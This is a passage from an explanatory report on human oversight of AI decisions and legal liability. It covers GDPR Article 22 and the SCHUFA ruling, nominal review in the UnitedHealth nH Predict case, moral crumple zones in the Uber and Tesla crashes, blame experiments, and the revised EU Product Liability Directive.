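The Court disagreed. The referring German court had found that a low score leads the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The Court held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies. It was also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not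 explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

SCHUFA therefore makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on an automated decision, though how much harder is less clear. The Court did not specify how often a lender must depart from the score before the score stops being decisive. The case also involved one company producing a score and another acting on it. Where a single employer runs the AI system and employs the reviewer, a court would still have to ask whether the reviewer had any real influence.

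Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a wider simplification of EU data law. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would abandon the article's structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise text among the member states dropped that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

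### Rules outside the EU

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. British companies may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, have a human intervene and contest it. Something like the old prohibition still applies, mainly to decisions that use specially protected data, such as health records.

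The British law is clearer than the GDPR about what counts as supervision. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. But the consequences of a decision being solely automated are now milder in Britain. If a clerk rubber-stamps automated refusals, a British bank usually has to offer its customers the safeguards, whereas an EU bank might have to stop making decisions this way.

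The change also moves human involvement from before the decision to after it. In Britain, a company can now leave human judgement to cases where someone complains. This might be a good use of reviewers' time, since complaints point to cases that may have gone wrong. But it protects only people who know they can complain and have the energy to do it. A Malaysian proposal to give people a right to human review of automated decisions has the same weakness.

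Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, covers much more than solely automated decisions about individuals. One of its basic principles is that humans must keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene in their decisions and behaviour, but the principle gives an individual supervisor little idea of what to do. Singapore has preferred voluntary guidance, including a framework for AI agents.

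### When review is only nominal

In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Proving that a review wasn't meaningful is difficult, as a long-running American lawsuit shows.

The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. The program compares each patient leaving hospital with records of millions of earlier patients to estimate how long that patient will need nursing home care. UnitedHealth used it for Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance plans through which many older Americans receive federal health cover.

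Two families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. According to their complaint, Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall, and UnitedHealth stopped covering his nursing home therapy after 19 days. His family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year, until he died. The complaint alleges that the company used an AI program in place of medical professionals and overrode the judgement of patients' doctors.

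UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions but serves as a guide to what care a patient may need. It said that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. By this account, qualified people made the decisions and a program advised them, which is the arrangement supervision rules call for.

Reporters at the health news site STAT found that in 2023 managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the program had projected, and that employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours.

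If that is right, the staff had the competence and training that Article 26 would require, and they were formally allowed to depart from the projection. But people who may lose their jobs for overruling a program too often don't have much authority over it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the company had given its supervisors a strong reason not to have fitting intentions.

The complaint's best-known figure is that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. This doesn't show that 90% of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But according to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal, so 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals, and nobody would review the rest. This is a serious problem for laws like Britain's that rely on people to request a review.

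American regulators had already required more than this. In February 2024, Medicare's administrators told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but must consider the individual patient's condition and may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. UnitedHealth could reply that its staff did consider each patient's condition, and a patient who receives a denial letter has no way to check.

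In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the families' seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the contractual duty of good faith survived only because UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court could therefore consider whether the company had kept that promise. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

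Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, give a name to what the families allege. The term, modelled on greenwashing, means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible without disclosing what the human does. Wilson, Swana and colleagues trace the phrase to control engineering, where there is an actual loop. In a remotely operated robot, information flows from the sensors to a person, and the person's instructions flow back to the machine. In a typical decision system, nothing flows back in this way. Being "in the loop" may mean only that somebody receives a copy, as with a forwarded email.

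Wilson and colleagues also argue that the law encourages the practice. The GDPR's protections for automated decisions apply only when no human takes part, so a company that adds a human, even an idle one, can leave the people affected with fewer rights. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed this loophole but did not close it. Wilson and colleagues think the loophole leaves the vast majority of AI systems outside the GDPR's protections, but they offer no count. *Humanwashing* is a short conceptual paper that proposes studies of real workplaces as the next step.

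Its practical advice is to ask what effect the human has on decisions, and what evidence there is of that effect. Measuring how often supervisors overrule the system can mislead. If a system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, a perfect supervisor would overrule it 20 times, but so might a careless one who picked 20 cases at random. A supervisor who never overrules a system is suspicious only if the system makes mistakes, so a regulator also has to know which decisions were wrong. That takes an independent check on a sample of cases, or the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and Articles 14 and 26 require neither.

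### Fines without compensation

Once the duties apply, a company that breaches them as a provider or deployer could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the amended text of the Act reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

None of this money goes to the people the AI system harmed. The EU's AI Office will enforce the Act against some systems, and its fines go into the EU's general budget. Authorities that set a fine must consider anything the company did to reduce the harm to the people affected, which gives the company some reason to pay them. But the Act gives those people no right to demand payment.

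People affected by an AI-assisted decision can complain to a national authority. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, they can also obtain an explanation of the decision and the AI system's part in it. This right is broader than the GDPR's because it covers most Annex III decisions that rely on a system's output, whether or not a person was involved. A job applicant whom a recruiter wrongly rejected on an AI system's advice could therefore learn why, and the employer might pay a large fine, but the applicant could still receive nothing for the lost job.

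The GDPR goes further, giving people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules. But if a real person took the decision, however badly, there may be no breach of Article 22. The applicant would then have to rely on other law, perhaps discrimination law, negligence or, for some kinds of harm, the revised Product Liability Directive. Unlike Lokken's family, a job applicant usually has no contract to sue on.

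## Who is blamed when a supervised AI system fails?

If an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may get no money but can still ask whose fault it was. Writers on AI fear two opposite answers. One is that nobody can fairly be blamed, which Matthias calls the responsibility gap. The other is that the recruiter who clicked "reject" will take all the blame for a flaw that engineers built into the system years earlier.

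Both fears could come true in the same case, because the responsibility gap is about who deserves blame and the recruiter's problem is about who gets it. When nobody clearly deserves the blame, people may blame whoever was closest to the failure.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argued that a human operator can protect a machine much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by folding up in a crash. When a complex automated system fails, the press and the public blame the nearest operator, who had only limited control over it, and the technology keeps its reputation. People then pay less attention to those who designed, managed or regulated the system. This effect can be accidental or deliberate.

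One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Shutting off the pumps did make the accident worse, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and had kept the reactor running.

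Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring aircraft on autopilot. One pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

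Elish traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does and the handover still goes wrong, the autopilot has by definition not failed, which leaves only the pilot to blame. US rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Those rules have not changed in decades, although computers now do most of the flying.

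Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine could deliver a dose while displaying a message that it had not. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to see that anything was wrong, and the machine had clearly not worked as designed. So operators are most at risk of unfair blame when an accident is sudden and public, they could see that something was wrong, and the machine did what its designers intended.

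Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. The article is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, and doesn't cover legal liability. Elish also gives no idea of how much blame operators deserve, which is needed to say that people blame them too much. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, did switch off the pumps, so some blame may be fair.

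### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. According to the NTSB's full report, the software switched its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions every time the label changed. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

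The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to give the driver time to take over. After that second it was too late to avoid the crash, and the software would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber had switched it off during testing to avoid possible radar interference.

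Vasquez was looking down. Phone records show she was streaming a video for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of it looking towards her phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this, saying she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

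The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing cause, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's poor oversight of vehicle testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. The NTSB also noted that research consistently finds people very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

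Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Polk (2019), the prosecutor who reviewed the case against Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter that gives no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law-journal comment. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that with a single operator in the car, a crash was only a matter of time. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019).

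Uber could have foreseen the failure, so this was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. Its engineers had chosen the one-second delay, its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators had reported people crossing outside crosswalks. After the crash, Uber changed the software to account for such pedestrians and removed the delay. It also changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's own braking could stay on. Nothing suggests that Uber could not have made these changes before Herzberg died.

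Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Many people helped to cause the failure, but she was the only one punished in the criminal courts. Elish's term, however, is for people who barely controlled the system. Vasquez deserved some of the blame because she had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and, if she had been watching, enough time to use them. Outside the criminal courts, the blame spread more widely, as Uber paid the victim's family and the NTSB criticised the company at length.

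*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when the car gives no alert, as happened to Vasquez. She would not have needed to respond instantly if she had been watching the road. It is harder to say whether anyone can watch a car drive itself for hours without losing focus. If most people can't, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the job.

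### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami also had to divide fault between an inattentive driver and a company's software. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

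In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the victims' side, responsible for the rest, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla has to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which is its third of about $129 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than make up for a loss. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial (Electrek, 2026).

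The punitive damages make it hard to say who was blamed more. McGee was twice as much at fault as Tesla, but Tesla owes more than five times its share of the compensation.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to throw out the verdict. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that it had warned drivers extensively, and that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded against it. Under Tesla's reading of the law, the $200 million in punitive damages would fall to about $128 million. Tesla also argued that jurors should not have heard statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

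In September 2026, Benavides's estate and Angulo told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). If the court agrees that McGee's recklessness was the only cause of the crash, the driver will bear all the blame.

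Elish noted in 2019 that Tesla sent its customers a mixed message. In 2015 Musk said that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel, but also that they must keep them on it and had not given up any responsibility. The jurors evidently did not accept that this warning put all the blame on the driver.

An earlier jury put no blame on Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes that case, the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking. The victims in *Benavides* were bystanders, who had not bought a Tesla, agreed to its warnings or misused anything. That may have made it easier for jurors to blame the company, but two verdicts are too few to tell.

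The two courts also had different options, since a jury in a civil case like *Benavides* can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court either convicts a defendant or does not. If prosecutors do not charge the company, the operator is the only one the criminal court can blame.

### How people assign blame in experiments

Researchers have given large groups of people invented cases to see how they divide blame between humans and machines. The results seem to conflict.

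*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. Participants read about a team of two that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. In some versions both members were human, and in others one was an AI system. The story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants then rated a human member's responsibility from 0 to 100, imagining themselves as that person in some studies and judging somebody else in others.

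People held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI system than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points. The largest gap was in ratings of another person's responsibility, which averaged 65.6 with an AI partner and 51.4 with a human one. The effect also held when people judged themselves, though they rated themselves less responsible than others. With an AI partner, participants in the last study gave themselves 55.6 points and another person 64.1.

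Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as bound by its instructions, so they treat its human partner as the one who could have chosen differently. This is close to a moral crumple zone, because the human takes on extra blame without having done anything extra. But the studies were not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed to their methods and predictions in advance. All four involved bank loans, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of work.

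An experiment on traffic accidents in South Korea may point the other way. In *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 6,200 people to act as judges. Each person read six cases, drawn from a set of 30, in which either a human or software alone drove the defendant's vehicle. They divided the fault between the defendant and the injured party, and set the damages for pain and suffering. The preregistered design had 4,200 participants and used legal language. In March 2026, the researchers gave the other 2,000 the same cases in everyday words, to see whether the legal setting changes people's judgements.

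The study's public registration, last updated on 31 March 2026, includes results only from a pilot with 300 people. The pilot found some evidence of bias about autonomous vehicles when people assigned fault, but not when they set damages. A short video explaining that liability encourages safety made no difference. A pilot of this size gives only a tentative indication of the main study's results.

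Of these studies, only the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) had people do any supervising. It recruited 280 people to watch ten videos of a delivery drone, and kept 274 after excluding unreliable data. In each video the drone got into trouble, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action. An AI system could grey out actions as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. In the final round every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

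Participants who had only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those who had a choice, but they did not hold the drone's developer any more responsible. This is the closest any of the experiments comes to a responsibility gap, because some of the responsibility seems to have been assigned to no one. However, the result concerns how people felt and doesn't show that nobody deserved the blame. Participants also felt about as responsible with two options as with six.

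A radiology study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, examined how jurors assign blame when a radiologist overrules an AI system that was right. The 282 mock jurors considered a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* explains that doctors then gave the patient a blood thinner, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% of jurors said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan once before seeing the result and again afterwards.

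The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, with the same consequences for the patient, but the second reading seems to have looked like extra care. Mitchell and colleagues also list looking at a scan before seeing the AI's answer as a remedy for careless approval, so in this case a practice that might improve supervision would also protect the supervisor. It takes more time, Bernstein told AJMC (2026). According to another AJMC article, nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the problem, which is the case that matters most for supervision.

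In an earlier study with the same invented patient, the team found that jurors were less likely to hold radiologists liable if they had agreed with the AI than if they had disagreed. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, jurors judged radiologists who had disagreed with the AI less harshly when told how often it makes errors. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that the greater risk of liability gives radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI, because if they overrule it and are wrong, the disagreement will be used against them in court. If radiologists are afraid to overrule the AI, they supervise it less effectively, and patients may go through unnecessary tests.

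### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from the choices the researchers gave people. In the loan studies, participants compared a human who had an AI partner with a human who had a human partner. In the Korean study, the autonomous car had nobody at the wheel, and participants divided the fault between the car's side and the person it had hit. If people there blame an autonomous car more than a human driver, they are not excusing a supervisor, because the car has none. People could consistently hold a car company responsible for its driverless car and a loan officer responsible for the AI system they work with.

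Another difference is how much freedom the human seemed to have. The loan officer could apparently have overruled the AI, while the drone supervisor with one available action could only accept that action or reject everything. Participants rejected everything in fewer than 2% of all decisions. Both findings fit the idea that people assign responsibility to whoever they think was free to choose. An AI system does not seem free, so its human partner gets more of the blame unless the design visibly leaves that person no choice.

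Freedom to disagree with the AI cannot explain the radiology result, because the radiologist had it in both versions. Jurors in that study judged whether the radiologist had met a duty of care, which is a question about effort, whereas participants in the loan and drone studies rated responsibility on a sliding scale. Someone could easily think a radiologist was careful but still responsible for the patient's injury.

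Blame also depends on who is judging. The drone supervisors rated themselves after a simulated crash that hurt nobody, whereas a jury judges a stranger in a case with a real victim. People gave themselves lower ratings in the loan study, which suggests that others might have judged the drone supervisors more harshly.

None of these studies closely resembles the Uber or Tesla cases, in which a supervisor was distracted and a company had designed the system badly. The studies also measure how people assign blame, and people can be wrong about who deserves it.

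### Should responsibility follow control?

One proposed remedy for both fears is that people should be blamed according to how much they could influence what a system did. Matthias's rule about the exploding candle rests on the same idea. In the usual philosophical version, which Faas and colleagues give, a person is responsible for a harm only if they helped to cause it and understood the situation well enough.

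To follow the principle, an organisation can either stop blaming supervisors who have no real control or give them real control. Uber partly took the second approach after the crash. It installed cameras that sound a chime when an operator looks away from the road for several seconds, and limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift.

The principle is hard to apply because people often share control. Elish asks where the engineer's agency ends and the operator's begins, and has no general answer. In Tempe, Vasquez could probably have saved Herzberg by watching the road, and Uber might have saved her by leaving the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on. Each may have had enough control to prevent the death without the other. Calling Vasquez half responsible because Uber was also responsible reduces her blame because her employer was careless, and Uber's blame is reduced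 in the same way. A jury can't avoid this if its percentages of fault must add up to 100.

How much control each party had also depends on the moment one looks at. One second before the crash, Vasquez could do almost nothing. At the start of the trip she could have put her phone away, and five months earlier Uber could have kept a second operator in the car. People usually describe accidents by working backwards from the impact, so they tend to consider the operator first.

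The Tesla appeal involves the same dispute. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a trade association of manufacturers told the court the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. If Tesla had no influence over how McGee drove, the principle supports the association. But the plaintiffs argued that Tesla's design and its claims about Autopilot encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. A company that influences how its customers drive has some control over their driving, even when a driver is distracted by a dropped phone.

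If responsibility follows formal control, a company could also shift responsibility to a supervisor just by giving them a button to press. The drone experiment suggests that supervisors might accept this, since people felt as responsible with two options as with six. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices" that change nothing. As with nominal reviews under the GDPR, a court would have to examine what the supervisor could actually do.

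A company could instead try to avoid blame by removing its supervisors and letting an unpredictable system run. It could then argue that nobody controlled the outcome, so nobody is responsible, which would bring back Matthias's responsibility gap. But somebody still chose to switch the system on. The owner of Matthias's office lift could not have predicted the executive's delay, but could have bought an ordinary lift. Control over whether to run a machine is much weaker than control over what it does. The weaker kind seems a good enough reason to make the owner pay for the missed meeting, but a poor reason to think the owner did anything wrong.

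## Who has to pay when AI causes harm?

Courts treat payment and blame separately, so someone like the owner of Matthias's lift can owe money without having done anything wrong. Who pays depends largely on which legal claim the victim brings, because each requires different proof.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to read chest scans. The tool marks a patient's scan as clear, although the scan shows a small tumour. The doctor who reviews the scan agrees with the result and sends the patient home. A year later another doctor finds the cancer, which has spread. The patient could claim against the doctor, the hospital or the company that provided the tool. The details vary by country, but the main ways to claim are similar across Europe and the English-speaking world.

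### Claims against the doctor and the hospital

To win a negligence claim against the doctor, the patient must prove that the doctor failed to take reasonable care and that this failure made the patient worse off. The missed tumour doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because careful doctors miss some tumours. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, and whether their practice has a logical basis.

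The doctor could argue that many competent colleagues would also have followed the tool's mistaken suggestion, because even very experienced radiologists did much worse in the mammogram experiment when the suggested grade was wrong. In Michael Bernstein's research, mock jurors were less likely to hold radiologists liable who had agreed with the AI than those who had disagreed. The patient could reply that a careful doctor reads the scan before looking at the AI's answer, but would need evidence that this is accepted good practice.

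A patient who proves that a doctor was careless can still lose without proof that the carelessness caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor wrongly told a man that a cancerous lump was harmless, and the delay cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected his claim by three votes to two because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

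The patient could also accuse the hospital of negligence, for example by claiming that it bought a tool nobody had tested independently or gave the doctor too many scans to review. The patient would have to show both that a careful hospital would have done better and that better arrangements would have caught this tumour. The second could be hard to prove, because a doctor with twice as much time might also have missed it.

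It is usually easier to hold the hospital liable through the doctor. Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for harm that its staff carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The patient has to prove that the doctor was negligent and was employed by the hospital. Proving employment can be a problem in the United States, where many hospital doctors are independent contractors.

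If the doctor was careful, this route gives the patient nothing, however badly the tool performed. Software is not an employee, so the hospital doesn't answer for the tool's mistakes as it does for the doctor's. Schneier and Sanders's proposal to treat an AI agent like a human agent would change that, but courts would have to decide what counts as a careless program. They might compare the tool with a competent doctor or with other tools on the market, and missing the same tumour could be negligent by one standard but not the other.

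### Claims against the company that provided the tool

Under product liability, the patient has to prove that the tool was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

Proving a defect is difficult because every diagnostic tool misses some tumours. The patient has to show that the tool was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and one scan is weak evidence of that. The failings of the Epic Sepsis Model became clear only when researchers examined thousands of hospital stays. The company would also argue that it sold the tool as an aid and that the doctor decided to send the patient home.

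### Strict liability

Product liability is often called strict because it doesn't require carelessness, but the patient still has to prove a defect. A stricter rule would make the hospital or the company pay for harm from the tool even if the tool worked as well as anyone could expect. German law has roughly this rule for cars. The keeper generally has to pay for injuries the car causes, even if the keeper drove carefully and the car was in good order.

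No general rule of this kind covers AI in hospitals. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of a failed EU law, notes that in 2020 the Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission did not propose such a rule.

Even under strict liability, the patient would have to show that the doctor would probably have found the tumour without the tool, because the tool did not create it. A patient might do this with evidence like the small study of British breast-screening readers, who found far more of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without it. But the study used specially selected cases, and a court might not apply its results to a different tool and a different cancer.

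### Why AI makes proof harder

Patients have long struggled to prove what went wrong in a hospital, and AI makes this harder. A patient may not know that the hospital used AI. The company that makes the tool holds the test results, and the version that read the scan may no longer exist because the company has since updated it. Even with full access, an expert may be unable to explain why the tool cleared the scan, since a system that learned from data has no single line of code that contains the mistake.

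AI also makes it easier for each defendant to blame another. The doctor relied on a tool that the hospital supplied, the hospital bought one that regulators had approved, and the company that sold it told doctors to check every result. All three may have been reasonably careful, in which case the patient would bear the whole loss under negligence law.

### What the revised Product Liability Directive changes

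The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes it easier for victims to sue the companies that make and sell AI. It replaces a 1985 law and is usually called the revised Product Liability Directive.

The Directive treats software as a product, whether a hospital runs it on its own computers or uses it over the internet. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information does not count as a product, so an e-book with bad medical advice is not covered. The Directive also does not apply to free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

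Courts can also order companies to hand over evidence. The patient must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible, perhaps with the scan and an independent radiologist's report. The court can then require the company to disclose relevant documents, and even to compile documents that don't yet exist. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets, but a company can no longer refuse disclosure simply by claiming secrecy, as SCHUFA could when it withheld the details of its credit score.

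The patient still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. However, a court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence it should
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction, like a glass bottle exploding in normal use

Once the defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

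The most important presumption for AI covers cases that are too complex to prove in the usual way. If the patient still faces "excessive difficulties" after the company has disclosed its evidence, the patient need only show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the harm, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. Suppose the documents show that the tool missed twice as many small tumours as the company had advertised. A court might well presume both the defect and its link to the missed cancer. The company could still try to rebut this, for example by proving that the tool reads scans like the patient's reliably.

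The safety-rule presumption could connect liability to human supervision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build systems that people can supervise effectively. If a provider has not done so, a patient could argue that the system breaks a mandatory safety rule and should be presumed defective. But Article 14 won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, so until then patients will have to rely on other rules, such as those for medical devices.

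### The reviewing doctor is not a defence

The Directive also weakens the company's best argument, that the doctor should have caught the mistake. If a defective product and someone else's act or omission together cause harm, the company's liability to the victim stays the same. The patient could claim the full amount from the company even if the doctor was careless too. The company could then try to recover some of the money from the doctor or the hospital under national law.

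Under the Miami verdict, by contrast, Tesla owes only a third of the compensation. Under the Directive, a bystander in the same position could claim all of it from the manufacturer if the car was defective. Only carelessness by the victims, or by people they are responsible for, can reduce the amount.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a warning label doesn't make a defective product safe. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration. Something similar happens to people who supervise AI, so a provider that knows about automation bias would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a doctor agreeing with a wrong answer. But courts haven't yet decided whether a tool that misleads its supervisors is defective for that reason alone.

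The Directive also deals with Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour, and it can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if it still controlled the software. It has a defence if the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product.

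Even so, the executive in Matthias's example would get no compensation for missing a meeting. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. It also excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. So a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejected, or a bank customer whom it refused a loan, has to rely on other laws.

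### When and where the new rules apply

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. If the hospital installed its tool in November 2026, the patient would have to sue under the old rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years. AI tools may come under the new rules sooner than most products, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one, even if the change comes from an update or the system's own learning.

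Member states have until 9 December to write the Directive into their own law, and most are behind. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted two states that had finished (Hungary and Croatia), 12 that had started, and 13, including France and Spain, that had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, bringing the total to at least three, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The Irish government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

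If a country is late in passing the law that the Directive requires, a patient generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, because directives bind governments. National courts have to read existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the patient might be able to sue the government for the delay, but neither is as good as having the new law.

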